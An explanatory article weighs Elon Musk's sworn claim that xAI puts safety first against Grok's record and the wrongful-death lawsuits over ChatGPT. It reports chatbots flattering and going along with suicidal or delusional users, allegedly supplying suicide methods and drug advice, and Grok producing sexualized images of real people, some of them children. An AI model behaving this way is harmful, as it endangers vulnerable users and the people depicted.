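# Grok's safety record and Musk's sworn claim that xAI puts safety first

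## What Musk said, and in which lawsuit

Grok is the chatbot and image generator of xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. People use it in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, which makes the rival chatbot ChatGPT, and he first sued the company in 2024. In September 2025, Musk testified under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI gives safety more weight than OpenAI does. He also said that nobody had killed themselves because of Grok, though people apparently had because of ChatGPT. The testimony became public in late February 2026.

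Both chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to answer whatever a user types. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and xAI released Grok a year later. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. The press has since used other names for the AI company. Claims Journal calls it "SpaceXSI" in *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), and Raw Story calls it "SpaceX Super Intelligence" in *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

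### The lawsuit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab. Musk was its biggest initial donor and left its board in 2018 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm and took billions of dollars from Microsoft.

Musk first sued in February 2024, according to Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The federal case, *Musk v. Altman* (number 4:24-cv-04722, Northern District of California), dates from August of that year. The defendants were OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. Musk alleged that OpenAI and its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded, and that Microsoft had helped. He asked the court to return OpenAI to a nonprofit structure, remove Altman and Brockman from its board, and award around $130 billion in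 damages to OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). OpenAI and Altman replied that his real goal was to undercut a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The trial opened in late April 2026. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and Musk said he would appeal.

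The verdict is not evidence for or against what Musk said about safety, because the case could be settled without deciding whose chatbot was safer. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that AI safety was not on trial, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. Grok entered the case mainly as a business. Before the trial, Musk asked the judge to keep evidence about xAI and Grok from the jury, calling it irrelevant and unduly prejudicial. She mostly refused. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she found Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant", particularly to xAI's corporate structure and how far it competes with OpenAI, and wrote that his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue. She did not allow a mini-trial about xAI's articles of incorporation.

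### The deposition and its dates

A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, usually in a lawyer's office without a judge or jury present. Lawyers for the other side ask the questions, and a court reporter records every word. In this case it was also filmed. The published *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from the same lawsuit, shows the format. Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, testified on video on 1 October 2025, with separate lawyers for Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft and himself.

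The oath matters less than it may seem to, because a witness commits perjury only by saying something he knows to be false, not by being mistaken or thinking too highly of his own company. Musk made what appears to be an honest correction in his deposition when he acknowledged that he had overstated his donations to OpenAI and lowered an earlier figure of $100 million to about $44.8 million, according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026). As the plaintiff, he also had an interest in winning the case.

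Press accounts are loose about when all this happened. The most explicit is AI CERTs' *Musk Testimony Fuels Safety Showdown With OpenAI*, on the site of a company that sells AI certifications, which has the recording in September 2025 and the court filing in February 2026. A newspaper account, The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has 'Cleaner Track Record'*, agrees on September but leaves out the year. Bizz Buzz, writing on 28 February, reported that the deposition had come out that week. An entry in an online incident monitor, OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), carries the date 27 February and no recording date at all, so a reader could easily suppose that Musk had just spoken. (The summary in that entry is AI-generated.)

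Two other dates could cause confusion. Bizz Buzz expected the trial in March, although Heath had already given the date as 27 April in a January article. In early January 2026, thousands of pages of other evidence from the case became public, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Heath does not list Musk among those witnesses.

The five months between recording and release matter for judging the testimony, because Musk could only speak to what had happened by September 2025.

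### The letter of March 2023

The remark about suicide came up in a discussion of an open letter that Musk had signed two and a half years earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, published the letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, enforced by outside auditors, which should ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

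When Kahn reported on the letter a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now shows more than 31,000 signatures.

The signers wrote about large dangers: floods of propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might outsmart and replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. They did not write about what a chatbot might do to one unhappy person. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related complaint at the time. Kahn quoted him as writing that the letter made it harder to deal with AI harms that were already occurring. The dangers he thought real included mistakes that cause financial or physical harm to individual people.

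The discussion in the deposition began with safety in the letter's sense, which is mostly about where increasingly powerful models might lead. But Musk's example of a safety failure was about the harm that a product already on sale does to its users. A company could be careful about only one of these kinds of safety.

### The exchange

Asked why he had signed, Musk answered that "it seemed like a good idea". Questions about his motives followed. OpenAI's side had reason to ask them, because on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the institute published the letter, Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada with himself as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The public learned of this only after the letter was out. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a news agency report from that spring,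 described the new company as an apparent rival to OpenAI.

A six-month halt on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, which was in front, and barely affected a newcomer that had no model yet. This raised the suspicion that Musk had a competitive motive, which he denied. "I just wanted AI safety to be prioritised," he said, in Bizz Buzz's wording.

The timing shows that Musk had a commercial interest when he signed the letter, and that most people who saw his name on it didn't know about that interest. It doesn't show that the interest was his reason for signing. He had been warning about runaway AI for years before he founded xAI, and the heads of other AI companies signed too, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create a popular image generator. The pause would also have bound xAI. The letter probably suited both his beliefs and his business. If so,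 his signature is weak evidence about what xAI would later do.

In the same discussion, Musk compared Grok with ChatGPT. The Hans India quotes the full sentence: "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT." Bizz Buzz adds that Musk suggested the ChatGPT cases would strengthen his lawsuit.

### Two different assertions

Musk made a general claim and a specific one, and news reports tend to blend them.

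The general claim is that xAI gives safety more weight than OpenAI does. It compares how the two companies behave in what they test, whom they hire and what they refuse to release. The claim has mostly reached the public in reporters' paraphrase, so it would be unwise to rely on its exact wording. Bizz Buzz reports Musk as arguing that OpenAI failed to adequately prioritize user safety as it raced to sell its technology, and The Hans India describes him as positioning Grok as the safer alternative. The Hans India's headline puts "cleaner track record" in quotation marks, but the article does not attribute the phrase to Musk.

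Musk's specific claim is the sentence about suicide. He said without qualification that, up to that day, nobody had ever died by suicide because of Grok. He added "apparently" to the part about ChatGPT, which suggests that he was going by what he had heard or read. Both parts use the words "because of", so they are claims about causes, and the death of a user who had talked to a chatbot would not be enough to prove or disprove either one. The sentence also covers only suicide, not nonfatal injuries, violence against other people, or harm to people who have never opened the app.

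Musk could be right that no suicide was due to Grok but wrong about which company takes more care, or the reverse.

### What the public knew in September 2025

Musk's remark about ChatGPT, which he qualified with "apparently", had some basis. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The case had drawn wide coverage by the time Musk testified, but no court had ruled on the allegation.

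News reports that carried the quotation in February 2026 mentioned more lawsuits than existed when Musk testified. The Hans India explained the remark as a reference to "lawsuits currently facing OpenAI", and Bizz Buzz mentioned several suits, some of them over suicides. Most of those suits came after the testimony, including seven that plaintiffs filed together in November 2025, so Musk had less to go on than the coverage implied. If lawsuits count as support, the later ones made his remark look better supported than it was when he made it.

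No comparable lawsuit over a suicide involving Grok was publicly known. In July 2025, however, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler, and xAI had apologized. The episode does not contradict Musk's statement about suicide, but it does bear on his general claim that xAI puts safety first, which he made only about two months after the apology.

At the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, between Musk's deposition and its release, Grok produced sexualized pictures of real people without their consent, some of them children, as Masnick and Bode recount in *Grok stories*. The California attorney general's office and European regulators opened investigations. Musk could not have known about the images when he was deposed in September, so it would be unfair to read the deposition as dismissing them. But he knew about them by the time he testified at the trial in late April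 2026, and he still presented himself to the jury as a leading advocate of AI safety, in contrast to an OpenAI consumed by profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Nobody had brought up the images in the courtroom by the time Axios published its account on 30 April.

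## What it means for a company to prioritize safety

Musk did not explain how his remark about suicide supported his claim about the two companies' priorities. As an argument, the reasoning seems to be:

1. People have killed themselves because of ChatGPT.
2. Nobody has killed themselves because of Grok.
3. Deaths of this kind are a fair measure of how much weight a company gives to safety.
4. So xAI gives safety more weight than OpenAI does.

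Musk made the two statements about deaths and stated the conclusion in his testimony. He never said that deaths measure a company's priorities, but the argument needs that premise. He may have meant the remark only as a jab at a rival. It would then give no reason to think xAI is the more careful company, so treating it as an argument is the more generous reading.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT have not settled the factual question of whether either chatbot has caused anyone's death. Even if Musk is right about both chatbots, his conclusion still depends on the premise about deaths, which is the weakest part of the argument.

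### Four meanings of the phrase

Someone who says that a company prioritizes safety may be talking about its promises. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, written policies on which dangers they test for, which results are unacceptable and how they respond to those results. Their executives also give speeches and sign open letters about safety. Such promises are easy to find and to make, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies did business or what they wanted from lawmakers. The institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

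The phrase can also refer to what a company spends and does, including how many people work on safety, what they test before a release, and whether anyone can stop a launch. Priority in this sense is relative to the company's other goals. A company that spends $20 million of a $100 million budget on safety gives it higher priority than one that spends $500 million of $10 billion, although the bigger company does far more safety work and may well sell the safer product. So Musk's claim could be true even if OpenAI employs many more safety researchers than xAI.

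Or the speaker may mean how the product behaves in tests. Researchers can write messages like those of a suicidal teenager, send them to both chatbots and compare the answers. This compares the products under identical conditions, which real use never provides. But a short test may miss what happens over months of conversation, and developers can train a model to do well on tests they know about. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warned that passing standard safety tests shows little more than basic functionality, and that companies with good scores still had products linked to serious harm.

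The remaining meaning is the harm that results, such as deaths, injuries or unlawful images. Musk's sentence about suicide is only about such harm, while his general claim is about how the companies behave. The sentence supports the claim only if harm is a reliable sign of how a company behaves.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Safety researchers distinguish outcome measures, which count harm that has happened, from process measures, which record what an organization does to prevent harm. Engineers often call them lagging and leading indicators.

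Outcome measures are useful because preventing deaths is the point of the work, and a company can't lower the number of deaths by publishing a better-sounding policy. But industries that relied on such counts have badly misjudged their own safety. *Better Safety Performance Measures Can Lead to Change by Improving Conversations*, an article about the oil and gas industry, rejects the industry's old premise that "if we do not have injuries, then we are safe", which is close to the premise Musk's argument relies on.

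In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had judged how well it was controlling the risk of such accidents mainly by its injury rates, which had been improving. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, found that these figures had given BP false confidence. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have different causes from explosions. The panel also warned that time without a major accident "is not necessarily an indication that all is well" and may make people complacent.

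Transocean, whose Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by certain statistical measures. Barr (2011) pointed out in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that those statistics left out the 11 people who died in the explosion. The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, pressed the company to disclose how it had calculated the figures.

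One of Transocean's measures was the total recordable incident rate, the number of work injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analyzed years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They found that 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the rate was random and that the rate had no detectable association with deaths. A company's past rate was of little use in predicting its future rate without at least 100 months of data.

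The reason is partly mathematical. Hallowell and colleagues treat injuries as following a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often rare events happen in a fixed period. If a company averages m injuries per period, its chance of having none in a given period is e^−m, where e is about 2.718. With an average of one injury, that chance is 37 percent. Such a company could therefore change nothing about its safety and still have no injuries in more than a third of its reporting periods by luck.

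Counts also mislead when companies differ in size. In an invented example from the same paper, a large company has 24 injuries in 6 million hours of work and a medium-sized one has 7 in 980,000 hours. The large company has more than three times as many injuries but a lower rate, 0.8 per 200,000 hours against 1.4. Even the rates don't settle which company is safer, because their plausible ranges overlap heavily (0.54 to 1.19 for the large company and 0.69 to 2.95 for the medium-sized one). The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, says in its review of an industry standard that companies are comparable only if the figures are rates. When Musk compared some deaths with none, he used counts rather than rates.

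Harm from chatbots is harder to count than injuries on construction sites. An employer knows how many hours its staff worked and usually hears about a broken arm, whereas a chatbot company may never learn that a user has died. The Poisson formula is also a worse fit, because it assumes that one accident does not make another more likely. A single bad update to a chatbot can reach every user, so harm may come in clusters, and a quiet year before the update would not be evidence against one.

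Process measures can fail too. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that BP's audits focused on whether the required safety systems existed and did not seem to check whether they worked. The panel recommended tracking both process and outcome measures.

### Hard cases

Imagine a careless company whose chatbot causes one suicide a year for every 10 million users, and a careful company whose chatbot causes one for every 100 million. The careless company has a million users and the careful one has a billion. (All these figures are invented.)

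The careless company should expect about one death every ten years, so it has a 90 percent chance of no deaths in a given year. The careful company should expect about ten deaths a year and will almost certainly have at least one. Anyone who ranked the two by deaths would nearly always rate the careless company safer, although its product is ten times as dangerous to each user.

The small company's clean record is weak evidence that it is careful. If it were as careful as its big rival, its chance of a year without deaths would be 99 percent instead of 90. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely to be careful or careless should, after one such year, put the chance that it is careful at about 52 percent. With 50 million users, the same clean year would raise that chance to about 99 percent, provided that people would have noticed any deaths. A record of deaths is therefore some evidence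 about safety, but it is strong evidence only with a lot of exposure, meaning how many people use the product, how long and for what. It is also better evidence of the product's danger than of the company's priorities, since a company can be careless and lucky in its design, or try hard and fail.

The Future of Life Institute set out to compare companies on the harm they do but did not rank them by deaths. It says self-harm, wrongful deaths and similar harms are often difficult to quantify, attribute to a product or compare across companies.

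A count of suicides among a company's customers misses harm to people who don't use its product. A company selling an image generator that customers use to undress strangers in photographs could get a perfect score on that measure, no matter how many strangers were hurt. Grok's image scandal is a real example of such harm. The institute's reviewers, who gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. The OECD incident monitor's entry on Musk's deposition also lists Grok's images as a harm, alongside the suicides that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT.

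A wider count would include those images, but people don't agree on how to weigh a death against a thousand humiliating pictures. Someone who thinks one death outweighs any number of pictures could accept everything in the last paragraph and still agree with Musk about which company's product has done more harm.

### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

BP had improved its record on falls while neglecting the risk of explosions, and an AI company could similarly reduce everyday harms while neglecting catastrophic risks. Much of the everyday harm from chatbots happens to one person at a time, as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or confirms a delusion. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to many people at once, for example if a model helps someone build a biological weapon or if people lose control of a powerful system.

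Preventing suicides takes different work from preventing weapons attacks. A company needs to know how its chatbot responds to distress late in a long conversation, and psychologists can help it find out. For weapons, it needs biologists and chemists to determine what an attacker could learn from its model, and then filters and security to keep attackers from getting that knowledge.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies separately on "current harms" and "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. China's Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety. Of the companies in Musk's comparison, OpenAI had a smaller gap, with a C and a D+, and xAI failed both.

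Efforts to reduce one danger may even worsen the other. One of the institute's reviewers suggested that in cases of psychosis and suicide, alignment (training a model to do what people want) is arguably working "too well", because the chatbot goes along with a user who badly needs to be contradicted. If so, a company could get better at making models do what users want and end up with a product that is worse for some vulnerable people.

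Outcome measures are useless for comparing companies on catastrophic risk. As far as the public knows, no chatbot has helped anyone carry out a mass killing with a biological weapon, so every company has the same record, including any that never checked whether its model could help. Musk's remark about suicide has no bearing on the large dangers described in the letter he signed.

### What would count as evidence

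Musk's general claim needs different evidence depending on which meaning he had in mind.

| Meaning | Evidence for Musk's claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promises | xAI's policy sets stricter and more measurable limits than OpenAI's, and names someone who must stop a release that breaks them | xAI's policy is vaguer, or leaves out dangers that OpenAI's covers |
| What it spends and does | xAI puts a larger share of its staff and money into safety, or gives up profitable releases that OpenAI would have made | xAI releases models before finishing its tests, or ignores its own safety staff |
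| How the product behaves when tested | Grok does better than ChatGPT on the same messages, in long conversations as well as short ones | Grok more often encourages self-harm, confirms delusions or gives dangerous instructions |
| What harm results | Grok causes less serious harm for the same amount of use, counting people who never used it | Grok causes more, or causes serious harm of a kind that ChatGPT does not |

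What a company spends, what it does and, above all, what it gives up should count most in judging whether it prioritizes safety. Delaying a lucrative product because of a worrying test result is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than any policy document. A parent choosing an app for a teenager has more use for test results and harm rates than for evidence of the company's priorities, because good intentions alone won't protect the child.

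The *AI Safety Index* draws on all these kinds of evidence, and OpenAI scored higher than xAI in all six of its categories. Overall, OpenAI got a C and xAI an F. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute also published the letter Musk signed, so he can't easily dismiss it as hostile to his concerns.

A weakness of the grades is that they rest mainly on public information. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. OpenAI answered the institute's survey and xAI did not, so some of xAI's low marks may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of safety work. Nondisclosure is a weaker explanation for the F in current harms, which depends largely on tests that outsiders ran and on incidents that were already public.

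## Deaths blamed on ChatGPT, and what has been proved

ChatGPT has probably contributed to some suicides, as Musk's first premise requires, but no court has found that it caused any particular one. When Musk testified in September 2025, one family had sued OpenAI over a suicide. By December 2026 families had sued over at least nine, and none of those suits had ended in a publicly reported verdict or settlement.

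### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. To win on strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless.

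The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist" and gave him information about ways to kill himself. In a passage that the Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted, they argue that a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help, whereas ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place". They also argue that OpenAI could have ended these conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, because it already uses similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

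OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. It called Adam's death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By OpenAI's account in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he also said in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* that OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the system.

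Both sides rely on the same chat logs. OpenAI gave them to the court under seal, so the public has seen mainly the passages that lawyers chose to quote.

### The suits that followed

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI knowingly released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users.

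Four of the seven people had died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, 23; Amaurie Lacey, 17; Joe Ceccanti, 48; and Joshua Enneking. (In a motion attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers give Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another.) The other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived and blame ChatGPT for delusions.

Shamblin's parents allege that GPT-4o caused his mental illness as well as his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case. Their evidence includes ChatGPT's reply when he indicated, at about four in the morning on the day he died, that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, quotes part of the reply, a farewell that ended "you did good".

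OpenAI called the seven cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. Later that month, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company promised to start with the facts and make its case respectfully.

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 11 December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court that month. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to the heirs' case in state court to go ahead, but Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

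In January 2026 Stephanie Gray sued over the death of her son Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. She alleges that ChatGPT rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, a children's book he loved, as a lullaby about dying. OpenAI called the death tragic and again said it was reviewing the filings. Gordon died in autumn 2025, after Musk's testimony, so Musk cannot have had this case in mind.

Several of the 2026 suits concern harm other than death by suicide. In May the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued over his fatal accidental overdose, alleging that GPT-4o had acted as a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy blamed her death on ChatGPT's advice about her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A California man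 with bipolar disorder sued in July, alleging that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

Two of the suits filed between May and October are over suicides. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* (2026) appears to cover the same case and gives the age of the woman who died as 24.

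The other case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In a press release by Tech Justice Law (2026), his family's lawyers say he was healthy and had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (ancient Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family alleges that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

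### Thirty-three suits and no verdict

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, so one judge in San Francisco manages them together before trial. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it. At least seven of the suits concern deaths: those of Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Ceccanti, Gordon and Adams.

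By 1 December 2026 the number of cases had risen to 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. Not all of them concern a death, and nobody has published a count of how many do. Two of the plaintiffs who sued in October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and say they are recovering from psychosis.

The cases are moving slowly. For the first eight alone, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 people from the companies, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, according to their motion in the Superior Court of California's file. The rulings reported so far are procedural and don't decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Murphy decided that the suits had enough in common to go before one judge. Seeborg decided that the federal case did not have to wait for the state one, partly because harm to another person and suicide could lead to different outcomes, according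 to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

One major dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings describe it as a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability, according to Focal News. The families argue that ChatGPT's design puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this is a product defect. If they win on this point, they will not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they will still have to prove that the defect caused the death. A strict liability verdict for a family would therefore support Musk's first premise but show little about OpenAI's priorities.

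The nearest precedent is a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia go ahead with product liability and wrongful death claims against the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the boy's death.

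### What "because of" requires

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, by OpenAI's count. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, more than 60,000 of ChatGPT's users would kill themselves every year even if the chatbot had no effect on them, and some would have talked to it shortly before. The fact that someone used ChatGPT shortly before a suicide is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the chatbot contributed to the death.

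Courts start with the but-for test. If the harm would have happened even if the defendant had acted properly, the defendant did not cause it. Courts compare what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had lacked the alleged defect, not if it had never existed. The Raines therefore have to show that Adam would probably be alive if, for example, ChatGPT had refused to discuss methods and had alerted someone.

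California juries usually decide causation using the substantial-factor test. The state's standard instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instruction normally adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for two causes that were each enough on their own, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. The substantial-factor test does not excuse whoever lit either fire, though the but-for test would.

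Suicide complicates these claims further because courts traditionally treated it as the person's own deliberate act, which broke the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They have made exceptions, for instance where the wrong caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. That may be one reason the plaintiffs' motion lists an "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all five of its death cases, including Raine's.

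An earlier illness helps both sides. It makes it more likely that the person would have died anyway, which is OpenAI's argument about Adam. But a company that causes a vulnerable person's death generally can't escape liability by showing that a healthier person would have survived. If Mathias Habib really had no such history, his family can argue more easily than the Raines that he would have lived but for ChatGPT, although a teenager can be ill without anyone noticing.

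Referrals to a crisis line are just as ambiguous. OpenAI cites more than 100 of them in Adam's chats as evidence that ChatGPT tried to get him help. His parents can cite the same messages as evidence that the software detected signs of danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. A referral may have done little if ChatGPT then went back to discussing methods, so it helps OpenAI most if the rest of the conversation was consistent with it.

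### Raine's case under the two tests

The families have to prove causation only to the civil standard of more likely than not. Suppose, using invented figures, that a boy in Adam's condition had a 2 percent chance of dying in a given month with a chatbot that handled him properly, and a 5 percent chance with the one he used. Of every five such boys who died using it, two would have died anyway, so the chance that the chatbot made the difference would be 60 percent, which is enough. If the chatbot had raised the risk only from 2 percent to 3, that chance would be one in three and the parents should lose, even though the risk had risen by half.

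No one can measure those percentages for Adam, so a jury would have to judge from the evidence. His years of suicidal thoughts suggest that his risk was already high, but he had lived through those years and died after months of discussing the thoughts with ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that he would have found the same information elsewhere, and his parents could answer that a website doesn't talk to a lonely teenager night after night.

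The Raines seem to have a stronger case on the first part of the substantial-factor test, because few people would call ChatGPT's contribution trivial if it gave Adam information that he then used. They could still lose on whether he would have died anyway, since the more than 100 referrals and his long history of suicidal thoughts are both relevant to that question. The misuse defense seems weaker, because a maker is generally liable for misuse it could have foreseen, and OpenAI could surely have foreseen that unhappy teenagers would talk to its chatbot about suicide.

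James Gatto, a lawyer who advises AI companies, told the ABA Journal that a death would not always make the company liable and that "each case could have different results". A loss for the Raines would therefore not decide Shamblin's case, where the farewell message is harder to explain away.

### Deaths that Musk's sentence leaves out

On 10 February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of people killed and injured there filed seven suits against OpenAI on 29 April. They allege that the company supplied a defective chatbot and failed to report the shooter after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026).

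Musk spoke only of people who killed themselves, so his statement covers Soelberg's death but not those of Suzanne Adams or the Tumbler Ridge victims. The shooting also happened five months after he testified. But the families' allegation may bear more directly on OpenAI's priorities than the suicide cases do. If OpenAI knew about the danger and did not tell the police, that was the company's decision, whereas a chatbot may give a harmful reply that nobody at the company saw or wanted.

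States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The attorneys general cite suicides among their examples of harm, but a state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product killed anyone. If the states won, OpenAI's reputation for honesty would suffer, but the case for Musk's first premise would barely change.

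### What OpenAI changed

In late April 2025, before anyone sued, OpenAI withdrew a week-old GPT-4o update that had made the model, in the company's words, "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). Adam Raine had died earlier that month, before the update came out, so it can't explain his death. The version he used may have had a milder form of the same fault.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about users in distress. The company acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations" and conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The second admission is relevant to the lawsuits because several of the plaintiffs describe exchanges that went on for months.

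OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if the family sets them up, and they would not have helped Shamblin, Ceccanti or Gordon, who were adults.

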